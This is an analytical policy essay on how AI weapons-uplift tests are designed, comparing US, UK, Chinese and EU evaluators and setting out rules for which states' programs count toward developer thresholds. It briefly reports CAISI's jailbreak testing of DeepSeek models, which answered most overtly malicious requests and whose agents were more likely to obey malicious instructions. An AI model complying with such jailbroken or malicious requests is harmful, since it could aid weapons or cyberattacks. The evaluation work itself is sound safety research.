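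Much of the testing has become secret since June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order creates a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities (quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Officials ask developers for up to 30 days of access to any model that meets the secret standard, before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the framework in August. The framework covers American models, but only their hacking abilities, not help with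 biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Trump also replaced a Biden-era national security directive on AI in June, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* notes that the new memorandum's section on AI threats leaves out the center. The article also reports that officials told the center to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the executive order.

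The center nevertheless published two assessments in July, both of Chinese models. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), it had stopped publishing research, it had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It still tests leading American models, according to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the public sees those models mainly as points of comparison in reports about China.

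### What the center measured in Chinese models

The first of these reports, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on September 30, 2025. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

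None of the findings concerns weapons uplift. The closest is the result on malicious requests, which measures how often a model answers but not whether the answer would help anyone. Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The only foreign models the center had tested were Chinese, so the report gave no evidence about, for example, French models.

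The table adds the four later evaluations.

| Chinese model and report date | Main American models compared | Main result | Weapons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | None in the published findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 40% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5% | None |
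| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind overall | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Refusals and detail in biology, but not accuracy |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The strongest American models at hacking | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 | None |

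The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center finds the ability values (θ) that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models had reached the same ability. On its scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

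DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The center replied that it had chosen its benchmarks in advance and that some were private, so no developer could have trained on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center may have a political agenda and disputes its claim that the gap is widening, since an independent index shows that the gap is roughly constant.

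For weapons, the bigger problem is that the "eight months behind" figure combines five subjects. V4 Pro scored 32% on hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but was only five and six points behind on the two natural science tests. A reader who took the combined figure as a measure of help with chemistry or biology would probably overestimate the gap.

The GLM-5.2 report is the only one with a biology test. CAISI notes that this test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". It measures detail by looking for expected keywords, so a wrong answer could score well. CAISI did not compare people who had the model with people who didn't. It also left the model's built-in refusals in place. A foreign weapons laboratory would remove them, so the test is weak evidence of what such a laboratory could get from the model.

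### Tests that assume a novice

The center has also contributed to a test for which the type of user is specified. It developed DualChem with the company Scale AI, which unveiled the test in October 2026. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale's research lead told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the aim was to study how much uplift "a novice" could get. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Accuracy across about 30 models was generally around 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models mostly answered even when they had recognized a question as possibly dual-use.

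DualChem included no novices, so it measures the model's knowledge, and readers have to infer how much a user would gain. It is still actor-neutral, because a correct answer counts the same whichever country the chemist lives in.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to measuring uplift. In 2024 it tested models on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology and compared the scores with those of people with PhD-level training. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it found that non-experts with AI were nearly five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The institute thus treats the user as a novice and uses scientists with doctorates as the benchmark. It works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research arm, which has long experience in defending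 against chemical and biological weapons.

Britain is also spending much more on this than the American center, whose budget FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts at $10 million a year. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The newspaper says one aim is to ensure that AI doesn't help "anyone" build a biological weapon.

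None of these tests measures what a team of government weapons scientists would gain.

### China and the European Union

China has no single counterpart to the American and British bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of China's leading state-backed institutes, has tested Chinese and foreign models on biology and chemistry. In July 2026 the authorities began to build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which have little to do with weapons.

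A national governance framework of September 2025 warns that extremist groups and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Like the ministers in Seoul, it addresses non-state actors and does not mention rival governments' programs.

Concordia AI, a private organization in Beijing, publishes monitoring reports on both American and Chinese models. Its first, in November 2025, compared 50 models from Chinese, American and European developers on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model's risk index rises with its dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. Concordia relies largely on public benchmarks, many of them by Western researchers, so its ratings partly reflect Western scientists' ideas of which knowledge is dangerous. The reports are the most even-handed public comparison of American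 and Chinese models, but benchmark scores don't measure how much a team of people would gain from using a model.

Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require access to a general-purpose model, which the American and British bodies cannot do. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help test for several risks, including CBRN weapons. The assumed user is the "malicious actor" of the EU's Code of Practice, a term that could include a state. The Office has no weapons laboratory, so it will depend on contractors and member states for the expertise to grade the models' answers.

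| Tester | Assumed user in weapons work | Whose knowledge sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| American center (CAISSI) | A novice in chemistry, none stated in biology | Chemistry experts recruited by Scale AI, and the center's staff |
| US Energy Department | Not public | American nuclear weapons laboratories |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly non-experts | Specialist scientists, with help from British defense scientists |
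| Chinese authorities | Extremists and terrorists | Not public |
| Concordia AI | None named | Mostly the authors of public benchmarks |
| EU AI Office | Malicious actors | Contractors and independent experts |

### Why nuclear tests can't easily be neutral

Scientists in many countries can grade a model's answers on a biology test, because medicine and biodefense require much of the same knowledge as biological weapons. Nuclear weapon design has few civilian uses, and governments keep the details secret. A German physicist could check whether a model's answer follows ordinary physics but would struggle to judge whether a warhead built from it would work. An American weapons designer could judge that but couldn't publish the reasons, because they would help someone build a bomb.

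The United States began a test of this kind in 1964. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. The instructions described the goal as a weapon that would give "a small nation" significant influence on its foreign relations. The laboratory judged the design credible in 1967. Much of the final report is still secret.

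The experiment measured what a small, well-trained team could do for a government, without specifying which one. But the people who judged the team's work had to come from a nuclear-armed state, and other countries had to trust their judgment. The same is true today when the US Energy Department tests a model or helps a company, as it did with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The department's weapons designers also know their own secrets better than they know what Chinese or Pakistani designers lack, so they may be better at recognizing help for a country's first weapons program than help for an advanced one.

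A government could get around the secrecy by reporting only a verdict. From 2007, British and Norwegian researchers worked on a way to inspect warheads without revealing their design. They built a device that took measurements inside a closed system and showed only a green or a red light. A nuclear-armed state could similarly report that a German or Brazilian model had passed or failed without explaining which answers were dangerous. But Norway helped build the device and could examine how it worked, whereas Brazil couldn't check how a panel of American weapons designers reached its verdict. Having French, American and Chinese panels assess the same model separately would make the verdict more credible, though each government might fear that its questions would reveal something to the others.

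### The case for each kind of test

Testing a rival's models is useful. American companies use Chinese models, and some Chinese developers publish little about safety, so the center's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions helps anyone choosing a model. The House committee's worry about surprise is also reasonable. But none of this shows which weapons programs would gain, because Chinese weapons scientists can use an American model if they can get one, and anyone in the United States can download a Chinese one.

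The argument for testing how much a model would help a specific rival's program is that uplift depends on what the program lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon requires experts in ten specialties and a model can replace only one of them. A general test would give the model a score of 10%. But if a rival's program already has the other nine experts, the model may supply everything the program lacks. If intelligence agencies know which experts the program has, a test built around that program would detect this.

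A test designed around particular adversaries relies on intelligence that may be wrong. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programs, but inspectors found neither after the invasion. The test questions would also have to stay secret, because publishing them would show a rival what to ask and which of its weaknesses the United States knew about. Allies and companies would have to trust the result without seeing the evidence. The test could also miss a program that nobody has discovered, or one that a friendly government starts later.

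An actor-neutral test avoids most of these problems, and governments can repeat it even if they disagree about who is dangerous. In practice, though, "any actor" has mostly meant a novice, because experts are scarce and a month of a skilled team's time costs far more than a written test. This gap is a reason to add better-equipped users to neutral tests rather than replace those tests with ones for named countries. A government could use intelligence to decide what a realistic team looks like, then publish the team's skills and budget without naming the country.

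### Joint tests in 2026

No published government test in 2026 appears to have included both American and Chinese testers. In the most prominent joint test, two allies, the US and the UK, examined Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model. They tested only its hacking abilities, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

Governments also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of testing practices and open questions, according to NIST. The United States, Britain, France and the European Union were among its founding members, but China was not.

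The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has shown that testing across blocs is possible. It regularly sends the same samples to laboratories in many countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to check that they can identify the chemicals. AI testers could do something similar with an open-weight model and an agreed set of chemistry questions, since each country could run the model on its own computers. Testers would find it much harder to agree on nuclear questions.

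## Can a threshold stay neutral when access does not?

A developer can treat every state alike when it measures how much a model helps with weapons, and still sell the model to only some states, if it keeps the measurement separate from decisions about access. This is hard because political judgments also affect which team the developer tests, which weapons it lists and whose gains it later excludes. The developer also needs a rule for which states count, and some of the obvious rules would give a company in Beijing a very different list from a company in San Francisco.

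### Measuring first, choosing customers later

The uplift measured in a test depends on the model, the reference actor and the baseline, not on a country. If an American tester and a Chinese tester give the same kind of team the same tasks, they should find about the same gain, whatever they think of each other's governments. The developer decides later who may use the model, and sanctions, alliances or trust can affect that decision without changing the measurement.

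The danger depends on both steps, and one can write it as a sum over states:

Expected harm = Σₛ Aₛ × Uₛ × Hₛ

For each state s:

- A is access, from 0 to 1, meaning how fully the state's weapons scientists can use the model. It is mostly a political or commercial decision. Security engineers affect it too, because a state may steal the weights or buy accounts through a front company.
- U is uplift, for example the years that the model saves the state's program. This is a technical question, but to answer it for a real country you need intelligence about what the program lacks.
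- H is the harm to expect from each year the state gains. It depends on the government's intentions, its rivals' reactions and whether nuclear deterrence works, so it is largely a political judgment. Someone who thinks a stronger arsenal prevents war could even make it negative.

An uplift test measures a reference team's gain, not U for any real state. That gain includes neither A nor H, so a developer can set a threshold on it without ranking countries. Choosing the threshold still involves a value judgment, but it concerns how many people the weapon could kill, and people in rival countries can share it.

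Anthropic's current policy roughly follows this separation. Its thresholds describe what a model can do. Once a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument must include judgments about who would use the model and what they would do with it. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy built on flexibility and strong arguments ultimately depends on trust in the company. The objection matters for neutrality because outsiders can check a measured gain more easily than a judgment about which users are dangerous.

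### One measurement, two programs

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer requires stronger protections when a model saves a reference team at least two years on a nuclear weapon project. The team needs eight years without the model and five with it. The model saves three years, so it has crossed the threshold.

Consider two real governments. One is a customer with an established arsenal and experienced designers. The other is a latent state with the nuclear material but few weapon designers. The developer refuses to serve the latent state, but its scientists get some use of the model through false accounts.

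| | Established arsenal | Latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Next warhead design | First bomb |
| Time without the model | 5 years | 4 years |
| Time with the model | 4.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Uplift (U) | 0.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Access (A) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Harm per year gained (H) | 2 points | 10 points |
| A × U × H | 0.4 points | 7.5 points |

The expected harm is 7.9 points. Someone who thinks a modern arsenal keeps the peace might change the first state's H from 2 to −2, which lowers the total to 7.1. A disarmament advocate who raises that H to 20 gets a total of 11.5. If the developer publishes the weights, A becomes 1 for both states, and the total rises to 25.4 with the original values of H. The reference team gains three years in every case.

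With these numbers, leaving out the friendly established arsenal hardly changes the total, but leaving out a friendly latent state would hide most of the danger. Critics mostly complain that American companies help American warhead designers. They might worry at least as much about a developer that leaves a non-nuclear ally out of its count because it is an ally.

### Where politics gets back in

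The choice of reference actor can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, even if no country is named. If the developer had tested a team from the established arsenal, the gain would have been 0.2 years, and the same model would have stayed below the threshold. Anthropic's reference team, which has money but lacks a leading specialist, is a sensible choice, but testing with it can miss help to programs that are already ahead. A developer could reduce this bias by testing two or three kinds of team and publishing each result, though this would be expensive.

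The choice of weapons can also favor some states. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory tests in the same four areas as Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which leaves out nuclear weapons. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), his essay of November 30, 2026 lists biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The national security area might include nuclear weapons.

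The best explanation for leaving nuclear weapons out is technical. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about biology because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote that building nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, whereas newer technologies could let small groups cause mass destruction. This is a good reason to put biology first when the user is a lone attacker, but a poor one when the user is a latent state that already has plutonium, as in the example above.

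A developer that measures only biological and chemical uplift can sound neutral because it never has to measure help to the world's largest weapons programs. Anthropic still restricts that help in another way. Amodei describes a hard-line prohibition in the company's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. It covers help with producing nuclear, radiological, biological, and chemical weapons, and he mentions no exception for any government.

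Under Anthropic's policy, some trusted users may be exempt from the filters. In the formula, an exemption raises A without changing the measured uplift, so the two remain separate. The company then estimates the risk that remains with its protections in place. If it assumes that trusted users are harmless, it sets their H to zero and leaves their gains out of the estimate. The company could avoid this by reporting exempted users' gains separately.

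Outsiders would probably not notice the omission. Anthropic may redact its published risk reports because of national security restrictions or contracts, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, and the officer responsible for the policy checks that major contracts are consistent with it. Staff could therefore notice a government exemption that the public can't see.

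The clause about a "credible governance regime" ties protections most directly to relations between states. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible thieves outside such a regime, so a model could need less security if a powerful country joined. Formally, this is about access, because theft is one way to get a model. But a threshold exists to trigger protections, so if those protections depend on who belongs to a political arrangement, part of the threshold's effect does too.

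Anthropic doesn't explain who would decide whether a regime is credible. But it recommends that countries harmonize their AI regulation, including their standards of evidence, which suggests a regime that any country with comparable rules could join. Publishing the conditions for joining would make the clause much more neutral.

### Four rules and six states

A developer that wants to settle which states count could choose among four rules:

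- Count every state. Help to any government's weapons scientists counts, including the developer's own.
- Count unlawful programs. Help counts only if a treaty or another binding rule forbids the program.
- Count states outside an agreed regime. Help counts unless the state has accepted a set of common rules.
- Count adversaries. Help counts if the developer's own government regards the state as hostile.

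The table applies them to nuclear weapons. The regime is a hypothetical coalition of democracies that includes the United States, France and Japan but not North Korea. The last two columns use the adversary rule, first for an American developer and then for a Chinese one.

| Whose gain counts? | Every state | Unlawful programs | Outside the regime | Adversaries of the US | Adversaries of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
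| United States | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| India | Yes | No | Unless it joins | No | Probably |
| Israel | Yes | No | Unless it joins | No | Unclear |
| Japan | Yes | Only if it starts a program | No | No | Probably |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

A fair test of neutrality is whether the same text would count the same states' weapons programs if a Chinese developer adopted it. Under the adversary rule, the answer would change for several states. China has had a mutual defense treaty with North Korea since 1961, regards the United States as its main military rival, and has a disputed border with India. Because the meaning of "adversary" depends on who is speaking, two companies could publish identical policies and be worried about opposite countries.

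### Count every state

The best argument for counting every state is that a weapon does the same damage whichever government built it. Governments and alliances also change, so a developer can't know who will control a warhead in thirty years, when the weapon and the knowledge used to build it may both still exist. If every state counts, the developer also doesn't need a list of exempt states, so it doesn't have to decide whether India's arsenal is legitimate or which intelligence agency to believe.

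Supporters of deterrence object that this treats every gain in capability as harmful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states with nuclear weapons behave cautiously because they fear retaliation, so a gradual spread might make war less likely. A milder argument is that a government whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire first in a crisis. If that is right, some help to an existing arsenal makes everyone safer.

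Disarmament advocates reply that deterrence has to work every time. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Waltz's critic Scott Sagan argued that military organizations are prone to such accidents and that new nuclear states would have them too. Deterrence supporters can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is evidence for their view, but eighty years is a short record for an event that might happen once in two centuries.

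A developer can count every state without settling this dispute, because deterrence affects H, while the threshold depends on uplift. A government that thinks help to its own arsenal is stabilizing can make that case when it asks for access, and the developer can weigh it then. Waltz's argument also doesn't justify exempting only friendly arsenals, because it applies to North Korea as much as to France. That exemption would need a further argument about why friendly governments are safer.

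A Chinese developer could adopt the text word for word. It would then have to count help to China's own warhead designers, and might have to answer to its government for saying so. An American company would face much the same difficulty. The Chinese developer would also have to do the tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for CBRN risks. Anthropic competes with these companies, but they could close this gap by publishing results.

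### Count unlawful programs

A developer that follows treaties states have already accepted doesn't have to invent its own standard. The rule also rewards restraint. Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons on the understanding that others would too, and a developer supports that bargain by treating a forbidden program as more dangerous than a permitted one. For nuclear weapons, an American and a Chinese developer would get nearly the same list, since both countries are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

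They would agree less about biological weapons, because they would read the same ban and believe different governments' accusations.

Disarmament advocates' deeper objection is that the rule turns a duty to negotiate disarmament into permission to improve the weapons in the meantime. A developer could reply that it is only following existing law. But an uplift threshold is supposed to show how dangerous a model is, and the rule can fail to do that when a country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three months after giving notice, the country is no longer bound by the treaty's ban. Unless the Security Council intervened, as it did with North Korea, help to the country's bomb project could then stop counting just as the danger grew.

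The rule is also late to cover latent states, since it would apply to Japan only once Japan started a program. For these reasons, lawfulness is more useful for deciding whether to serve a particular laboratory than for setting a threshold.

### Count states outside an agreed regime

This rule is attractive because a country can change its own position by accepting the terms. Amodei proposes a coalition of this kind. Its members would coordinate their AI safety rules, share chips, defend one another, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. It would start with democracies and admit less aligned countries that met its standards. Ideally the whole world would join, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs.

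He doesn't propose leaving members' weapons programs out of uplift thresholds. If a developer used his coalition to exempt them anyway, a country could meet every condition while expanding its arsenal, because none of the standards he lists limits members' own chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs. Mutual defense would even include military research with AI. A regime whose members opened their laboratories to inspectors would be a better basis for an uplift rule, but nobody has agreed to one for AI. Until states do, a rule that exempted only members of such a regime would count every state's program.

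China's government would object to the membership terms. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that divide countries along ideological lines and hold back others' AI development. Amodei's coalition would be open to anyone who met its standards, but those include rejecting AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of, so China would have to change how it governs to join. Supporters may think that is a good condition, but it has little to do with who is safest with a weapon, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to adopt a text that excludes its own country.

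### Count adversaries

This rule is openly partial, and its best defense is that governments really do differ in how they would use power. Amodei has made the fullest version of this argument, although he makes it about who should lead in AI and doesn't say that thresholds should ignore help to democracies. It has several steps:

1. AI may soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Of 100 million such geniuses, Amodei writes, a government could assign ten million to weapons research. In an earlier article, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) had already named designing new weapons as a task that AI might complete by 2027.
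2. A country without such AI, or even three years behind, might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against Marines of the Second World War.
3. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out repression, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could replace them and make a dictatorship permanent.
4. Democracies should therefore lead. A comfortable lead would also leave time for safety, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions.

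Anthropic wants the lead over China to be 12 to 24 months. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate on the company's behalf that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first".

In terms of the formula, the argument gives authoritarian governments a high H and democracies a low or negative one. It is most persuasive on access, because a company that expects a government to use its model for repression has a good reason to refuse to sell that government the model, whatever any weapons test shows. A delay in late 2026 also gives the claim about safety some support. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei announced the postponement of a stage of training by at least six weeks, in an essay he presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic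 în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, gives the company's estimate of its lead over large Chinese developers as six to 12 months. Anthropic was thus willing to risk between roughly an eighth and a quarter of its lead, which it could hardly have done without a lead.

### The objections to a lead by democracies

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. If China reacts to an American lead by speeding up its own weapons research, H for help to the United States should include the harm from that reaction, which makes it higher than it looks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar complaint about the coalition, calling it "Cold War logic in AI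 clothing".

China probably already wants to lead in AI and would keep trying if the United States slowed down, as Amodei's defenders can argue, but how hard it tries may depend on what it fears. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei favors using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, approves of the strategy as a peaceful way to bring democracy to China. An official in Beijing who read either article would have some reason to think that a U.S. lead in AI is meant for more than defense.

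Amodei's premises also give countries such as France and India a reason to worry about American power. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns that if one country's military controlled such AI and others had nothing equivalent, it is hard to see how the others could defend themselves. Amodei accepts part of this concern, as he wants limits on how democracies use AI at home and worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button". Those limits protect a democracy's own citizens better than they protect foreigners.

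Chinese officials could also dispute the values he would assign to H. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has refused to make that promise. By that standard, helping Chinese warhead designers is less dangerous than helping American ones. American officials reply that nobody can verify such a promise and that China's arsenal is growing quickly. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither side has a test that would settle the dispute.

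A company that profits from being on its government's side isn't a neutral judge of which governments are dangerous. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies winning large defense contracts as the idea of a race with China took hold, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep a developer's view of autocracies out of its uplift measurements, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about them.

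A developer could hold Amodei's view and still count every state in its thresholds, then refuse adversaries at the access stage. This would be just as secure, because the refusal would be just as firm, and the developer's test results would mean the same thing to readers in Beijing and New Delhi. Amodei's own argument suggests this approach for biological weapons. He is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biology may be one narrow area where rivals can agree on restraint. He cites the treaties that ban these weapons and observes that "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".
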